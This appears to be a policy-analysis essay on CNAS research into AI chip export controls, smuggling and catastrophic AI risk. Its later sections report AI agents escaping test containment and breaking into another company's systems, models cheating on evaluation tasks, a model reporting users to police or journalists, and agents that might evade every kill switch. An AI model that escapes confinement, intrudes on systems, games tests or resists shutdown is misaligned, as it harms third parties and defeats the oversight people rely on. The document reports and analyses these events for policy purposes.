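Huang's testimony established that chips are smuggled, but not how many. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and got no clear answer, according to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026). Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023. Three weeks earlier, Washington had barred chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, and four days earlier, a new Singapore company had taken over ownership of Megaspeed. Megaspeed had no customers and ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips.

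Huang said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because the company seemed unwilling to let inspectors look at some of its boxes. Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. If so, a seller's own blacklist does little once other companies have its chips, which is the problem Fist and his co-authors described.

Investigators have not established whether Megaspeed sent chips to China, and Huang said he believed it had not. If it did, that would be an example of the cloud company route, which Grunewald and Fist considered unlikely to be a major one in 2024. If it kept the chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba, location verification would not have detected a problem, because the chips would have been where they were supposed to be.

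### Selling or renting

By the time Congress was investigating smuggling, the Trump administration had already made it legal to sell some of the same chips to China. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip and AMD its MI325X to China in return for a 25 percent fee to the U.S. government. A year earlier, Grunewald and Fist had counted black market listings for the H200 and one other chip.

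The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into effect in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, BIS no longer presumes refusal and now judges separately each application for chips up to a performance limit set around those two products. The sales must not take manufacturing capacity away from American customers. Chinese buyers must have adequate security procedures and screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

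Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's announcement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Supporters of this view argue that Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia chips will find it hard to switch. They also argue that export controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency, because a developer who can't buy from Nvidia becomes a guaranteed customer for Huawei.

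Janet Egan rejected this reasoning in "Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology". According to CNAS's summary, she considers the idea that sales can trap China in the American ecosystem an illusion. She and Lennart Heim, a specialist in compute governance, argued in "America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China" that selling chips outright reduces the American lead in AI for little benefit.

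The evidence on China's dependence on American chips partly supports both sides. Of 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, according to Grunewald and Fist. Chinese developers prefer American hardware, but they kept that preference through more than two years of export controls. Each American chip sold is therefore also valuable to them. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

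The argument about self-sufficiency is stronger, and Fist, Burga and Chilukuri accepted a version of it when they warned that broad controls push foreign firms away from American suppliers. But selling chips to China would not remove its motive to make its own. China's dependence gives Washington leverage only if Washington might one day cut off the supply, and that possibility gives Beijing a good reason to support Huawei whether or not Nvidia is selling. Egan is therefore more persuasive about the long run, though sales might still slow Huawei for a few years by taking some of its customers.

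Renting out chips keeps the hardware under the cloud company's control. The company can see how much compute a customer uses, and can end the contract if relations worsen or the customer turns out to work for the military. Once a chip is in a Chinese data center, that control is permanently lost. But a model trained on rented chips is as capable as one trained on purchased chips, and the customer keeps it after the contract ends. Renting protects the American lead only if someone limits how much compute each customer gets and checks who the customer is.

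### New rules and the Chip Security Act

The remote access rule of November 16, 2026, restricted chip rentals. Its license requirement could in principle allow the kind of supervised rentals that Egan and Heim might accept. For now, though, the US government is willing to consider selling H200s to China while it restricts large-scale rental of more powerful chips, which is close to the opposite of their advice.

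Congress has concentrated on tracking. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. That version would have required location verification on restricted chips within six months, and exporters would have had to tell BIS if the verification no longer showed that a chip was outside the countries of concern.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a weaker version in March 2026. Its text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Pings are one option, but Commerce could choose periodic inspections instead. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that owners can move the evidence if they know when inspectors are coming. The Malaysian case supports this objection, since the broker rented a data center to pass an inspection.

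The chip industry has questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). At the December hearing Huang said that Nvidia had already deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence, which helps locate its chips. It is now hard to argue that basic tracking is infeasible, though it is still unproven against a determined attacker.

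In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export control measures to the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The chip bills before Congress include the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would keep Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from China for at least 18 months; and the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking machines. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip bills for the first time on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). The Chip Security Act was still not law on December 5.

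There is little direct evidence that CNAS influenced these decisions. A congressional letter cites the center's smuggling estimate, but otherwise officials' actions only resemble CNAS proposals. BIS asked the public for hardware-based proposals in October 2023, three months before "Secure, Governable Chips" appeared. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act five months after Fist, Burga and Chilukuri recommended location verification, but a month before the smuggling study appeared. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the writing of the remote access rule, according to the notice in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). Members of Congress had been trying to close the gap it addresses since at least April 2024.

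## Research on catastrophic AI failures

Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers examined catastrophic AI failures in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024). Withers, Janet Egan and others in the program have since proposed ways to detect such failures and limit the harm.

### What counts as an AI catastrophe

Drexel and Withers classify crises by how far they strain a government's ability to respond. Local authorities can deal with an emergency, and regional authorities with a disaster. A *catastrophe* needs the highest level of state response, and even then the government at first manages it badly or not at all, so many people die or the economy suffers severe damage. An *existential* event would overwhelm every state and end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization. They wanted officials to stop treating "catastrophic" and "existential" as synonyms, because disputes about extinction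 were distracting from nearer dangers.

Under this definition, the same failure could be a disaster in a well-prepared country and a catastrophe in a less prepared one. Emergency planning can therefore keep an accident from becoming a catastrophe. But officials may not learn how serious a new danger is until their response has failed.

The report distinguishes four sources of risk and shows how they might combine, using the example of a financial meltdown caused by AI trading. New capabilities could let trading programs handle far more money than before. A technical fault could make one program trade for profit in a way its owner never intended. Programs at other banks could react within moments, and staff who had come to rely on them might no longer know how to step in. Competition might also have pushed the banks to skip tests. Drexel and Withers thought such problems were most likely to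 cause a catastrophe when they occurred together.

In June 2024 they wrote that systems built with deep learning, the technique behind chatbots, did not yet significantly change catastrophic risk in any one field. They wanted agencies to use this time to study AI in areas such as finance and nuclear command, support better testing, and plan for AI catastrophes that begin abroad.

They thought such catastrophes were especially likely to begin in China, because of the Communist Party's rush to develop AI, its poor record of handling crises and its censorship of news about accidents. But in summer 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests, according to a summary in CNAS's list of reports. These disclosures don't refute the claim about China, since none involved a catastrophe and censors could hide similar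 failures there. Still, they are a good reason for American planners not to concentrate on accidents abroad.

### Biological risks

Two months later the program published *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), in which Drexel and Withers found that AI's effect on biological risk had so far been marginal. Experts disagreed about how easily terrorists could make a biological weapon. The optimists pointed out that producing, storing and spreading one is much harder than most people realize.

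Drexel and Withers named four developments to watch rather than trying to predict when this would change: how well general-purpose AI models can guide laboratory work, how far automated laboratories reduce the need for skill, and progress in two kinds of research that could make pathogens more selective or more dangerous.

AI has quickly become better at solving practical problems in virology. Egan and colleagues reported in November 2025 on a test of this skill. In July 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo outscored 43 percent of the experts who took it, and by 2025 the company's o3 outscored 94 percent. Most virologists surveyed had expected that no model would surpass a top team until after 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI added stronger biological safeguards to their systems in 2025.

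It is therefore no longer safe to assume that AI's contribution is marginal. But the test measures advice, and a person with good advice still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The evidence shows that good advice has become easier to get, but it provides little information about the other barriers.

To control access to materials, Drexel and Withers recommended stronger screening by companies that make DNA to order. According to the Belfer Center at Harvard, existing U.S. frameworks improve screening for federally funded research but do not bind every private supplier. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* also recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the U.S. government's main body for testing advanced AI, lead tests of specialized biological design tools. If such tools approached catastrophic capabilities,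 Drexel and Withers would require licenses for a narrow group of them.

### Cyberattacks and cyber defense

In *Tipping the Scales*, Withers (2025) asked whether AI will help cyber attackers or defenders more. Attackers start with an advantage because they need only one weak point, while defenders have to protect everything. Withers found that AI had, on balance, reduced that advantage so far. It can monitor a large network around the clock and react as fast as an automated attack. Defenders can also pool their data, which is difficult for attackers, who work in secret.

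Withers described three conditions that could shift the advantage to attackers. One is that the best AI becomes expensive to run. Ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run on one more machine, but advanced models do better with more computing time. If a thorough check costs $1,000 per program, a company with 500 programs would have to spend $500,000, while an attacker could check five of them for $5,000 and hope to find a flaw.

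This argument is weaker for widely used software, because one fix by the manufacturer can protect every customer. The price of a given level of AI capability had also fallen at least tenfold each year since 2020, as Withers acknowledged, so the cost problem mainly concerns the newest models.

Another condition is that AI learns to carry out an entire cyberattack without human help. The most sophisticated attacks have often taken months of preparation and thousands of hours of work. Withers thought this helped explain why cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If AI removed the delay, a government could time an attack to support an invasion, and the two sides could escalate faster than diplomats could intervene. This is his most worrying argument, because better defensive AI would not speed up diplomacy.

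The last condition is that AI stays unreliable. A hospital cannot accept a defensive system that sometimes shuts down the wrong machines, but a reckless attacker loses little when an attempt fails. Withers included *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues aims or uses means its developers did not intend, among these reliability problems.

He gave the attackers' side more space because a shift in their favor would be so damaging, and said that the evidence for it was not necessarily stronger. His seven recommendations would help in either case:

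1. Make software companies more accountable for well-known kinds of security flaw, partly through the government's own purchasing.
2. Pay for research that helps defenders more than attackers, such as AI that can verify mathematically that a program is free of certain flaws.
3. Give CAISI a permanent legal basis and stable funding, and give a federal body the right to test the most advanced models or to require tests.
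4. Give BIS enough money to enforce the chip controls.
5. Clarify when an AI developer is liable for a cyberattack.
6. Help developers protect their models from theft.
7. Promote international norms on who is responsible for the actions of automated systems.

Withers also discussed releasing powerful tools in stages, so that the people who maintain critical software could repair it before everyone else got access. He left open whether a stronger model finds every flaw that a weaker one would. If it doesn't, the head start would help less, because an adversary with a weaker model could still find flaws that the defenders had missed.

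### Preparedness and American leadership

In "Prepared, Not Paralyzed", Egan and colleagues argued that managing the risks of AI would help the United States stay ahead. They reasoned that people and businesses adopt technology they trust, and that a single terrible accident could lead to rules that hold back the whole industry. As a warning, they cited nuclear power, where U.S. approval of new reactors stopped for more than 30 years after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, even though the American accident killed nobody.

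The nuclear example partly weakens their case. The containment system at Three Mile Island worked, but the public still turned against nuclear power, so safeguards that limit the harm from an accident may not limit the political reaction to it. Aviation is a better example. Early airline leaders asked for federal regulation because they expected official safety standards to win over passengers, and air travel grew enormously under that regulation. Egan and her co-authors acknowledged that aircraft fail in more obvious ways than a general-purpose technology does.

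Most of their nine recommendations would change the government more than the companies. They wanted a working group on AI and national security, led by the White House science office and the National Security Council, to write plans for specific emergencies and report regularly to Congress. Agencies would rehearse AI incidents with companies and nonprofits. Congress would protect employees who report dangers at AI companies. The United States would also discuss incident response with other governments, including China's.

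They proposed an AI Security Review Board to investigate serious incidents and publish its findings. They modeled it on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which completed three major investigations with part-time members and no power to demand documents. The Trump administration dismissed that board's members in early 2025. The proposed board would have full-time members and could issue subpoenas. Subpoena power is essential because without it an investigator depends on the goodwill of the company under investigation.

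The most expensive proposal was to give CAISI $59.2 million a year. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and got its present name in June 2025. It examines advanced models for abilities that threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave it access to their models, and both reported in 2025 that the work had exposed weaknesses in their safeguards.

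The $59.2 million would pay for 100 employees ($34.2 million), contracts, grants, events and travel ($20 million) and computing ($5 million). The estimate assumes an average salary of $190,000, while OpenAI was then offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for a job on its own evaluation team. With the full budget, CAISI could therefore hire many more people but could not match the companies' pay.

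### Too much regulation or too little

The Trump administration's main objection to such ideas is that regulation would slow American companies while Chinese competitors carried on. Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that excessive rules would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies", and the report's title alludes to this remark. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that broad overregulation stifles innovation and concentrates power.

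Egan and colleagues took this seriously and cited Europe as a warning. European organizations contributed to almost a fifth of notable AI models in 2021 but only 5.2 percent in 2024. The International Monetary Fund estimated that the European Union's AI Act could reduce the productivity gains from AI by 15 percent. The fall in Europe's share is weak evidence against the Act, which took effect only in August 2024. Older rules may have contributed to the fall, but so did American companies' much greater spending.

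The objection also has little force against most of what Egan and her co-authors proposed, because a better-funded testing center or an emergency plan does not delay a product. Mandatory testing could, but they proposed only that the government prepare a plan for it in case voluntary cooperation failed.

People who think the danger is severe will find that too little. More than 1,000 technology leaders, including Elon Musk, signed a letter in early 2023 that called for a pause in training models larger than GPT-4. Egan and her co-authors replied that a pause would have deprived the United States of major breakthroughs. They were probably right about the models of 2023, but that does not settle what to do about far more capable ones.

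A more practical criticism is that companies have reasons to stay silent. Anthropic drew criticism when it disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model would sometimes contact the police or journalists about a user's apparent misconduct. Other companies' models turned out to behave similarly, but Anthropic was the one that had disclosed it. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to work with the government on tests for weapons risks. If the government waits for proof that voluntary reporting has failed before it imposes mandatory rules, a company can delay those rules by concealing its problems. Withers had avoided this problem two months earlier in "Tipping the Scales" by asking Congress for the power to require tests without waiting for voluntary arrangements to fail.

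### The response to the July 2026 incident

In March 2026 Ben Hayum, Egan and Withers advised CAISI on AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human supervision. In CNAS's *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026), they wrote that organizations now had to trust a system's judgment as well as its ability to follow instructions. They expected that without mature security frameworks, companies would either hold back from using agents or keep using them until a serious breach forced a disruptive correction.

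On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into another company's systems, with no human directing them. This was an unintended harm of the kind Danzig had predicted in 2018. Ten months before the disclosure, Withers had judged that an AI able to execute an entire cyberattack was still speculative, and the incident made that judgment out of date.

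Ruby Scanlon and Egan responded six days later in CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026). They treated the incident as a clear case of misalignment and part of a wider pattern. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, had found that at least one in six of leading models' successes on its hardest tasks involved cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that every leading model it tested either cheated or tried to. Scanlon and Egan set four priorities for Washington.

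**Alignment science.** They argued that making AI reliably follow human intentions still requires new discoveries, and that competition discourages companies from doing this slow work. They proposed that the government bring the companies together and assure them that cooperating on alignment would not break antitrust law. This is the least substantial of the four proposals. It removes an obstacle to joint research but provides no money for it, while the leading U.S. companies were expected to spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

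One of the models in the July incident was more capable than anything OpenAI had released. In early 2026, the models developers used internally were about two months ahead of their public ones, and no federal body oversaw what the internal models could do. Scanlon and Egan wanted the White House to extend the AI oversight framework in Executive Order 14409 to powerful models used internally. This proposal fits the incident best, because a rule that applied only at public release would have come too late. They also wanted companies to give outside evaluators more access.

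Scanlon and Egan called for companies to report serious incidents, including those that never leave their own networks. Egan's earlier paper, "Prepared, Not Paralyzed", had held mandatory information sharing only as a fallback. Requiring every company to disclose its failures would also reduce the disadvantage of being open about them. But a company can report only what it notices, and OpenAI apparently did not know what its models had done until the victim publicly described the intrusion about a week later. Scanlon and Egan therefore wanted the rules to cover companies' monitoring and security practices too.

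CAISI had about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for the UK institute. Scanlon and Egan cited estimates from CNAS and two other think tanks that it needed $59 million to $100 million. The comparison with Britain somewhat exaggerates the gap in government expertise, because CAISI can also draw on specialists at the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, but $10 million is still very little for a body that has to keep up with several of the world's richest companies.

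Analysts outside CNAS also saw a failure of government. In *Out of Bounds*, a CSIS commentary, Mehta (2026) found deep flaws in both the developers' cybersecurity and the regulatory structures for AI.

Hayum considered a worse outcome in CNAS's *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*. He warned that sovereign agents could threaten national security, according to Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026). The term is unrelated to the "sovereign AI" that governments want to buy.

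The order of the program's priorities matters if a loss of control could be irreversible. Incident reports and review boards help people learn from a failure, but they would be of little use against an agent that nobody could switch off. Testing and oversight before a company uses a model, even internally, would matter much more. The summer's disclosures are only limited evidence that such an agent is near. Escaping a test environment is much easier than surviving for months while companies and governments try to shut the agent down, and in July the victim cut off the intruders' access and repaired the flaws.

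### Which proposals took effect

Several of the measures CNAS researchers recommended already existed in some form or were before Congress at the time. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, two months before "Prepared, Not Paralyzed" appeared. The law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already told agencies to update their emergency playbooks for AI and to set up a center for sharing information about AI security threats. "Prepared, Not Paralyzed" added that AI companies should take part in both.

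Federal legislation moved more slowly. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, but Congress had taken no further action on it by November. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, 2026, almost four weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, so the bill was not a response to the incident or to CNAS's work on it. In late July, the federal government was still learning of many serious incidents only through voluntary disclosure, and CAISI's budget was still far below the $59.2 million that Egan and her co-authors had requested eight months earlier.
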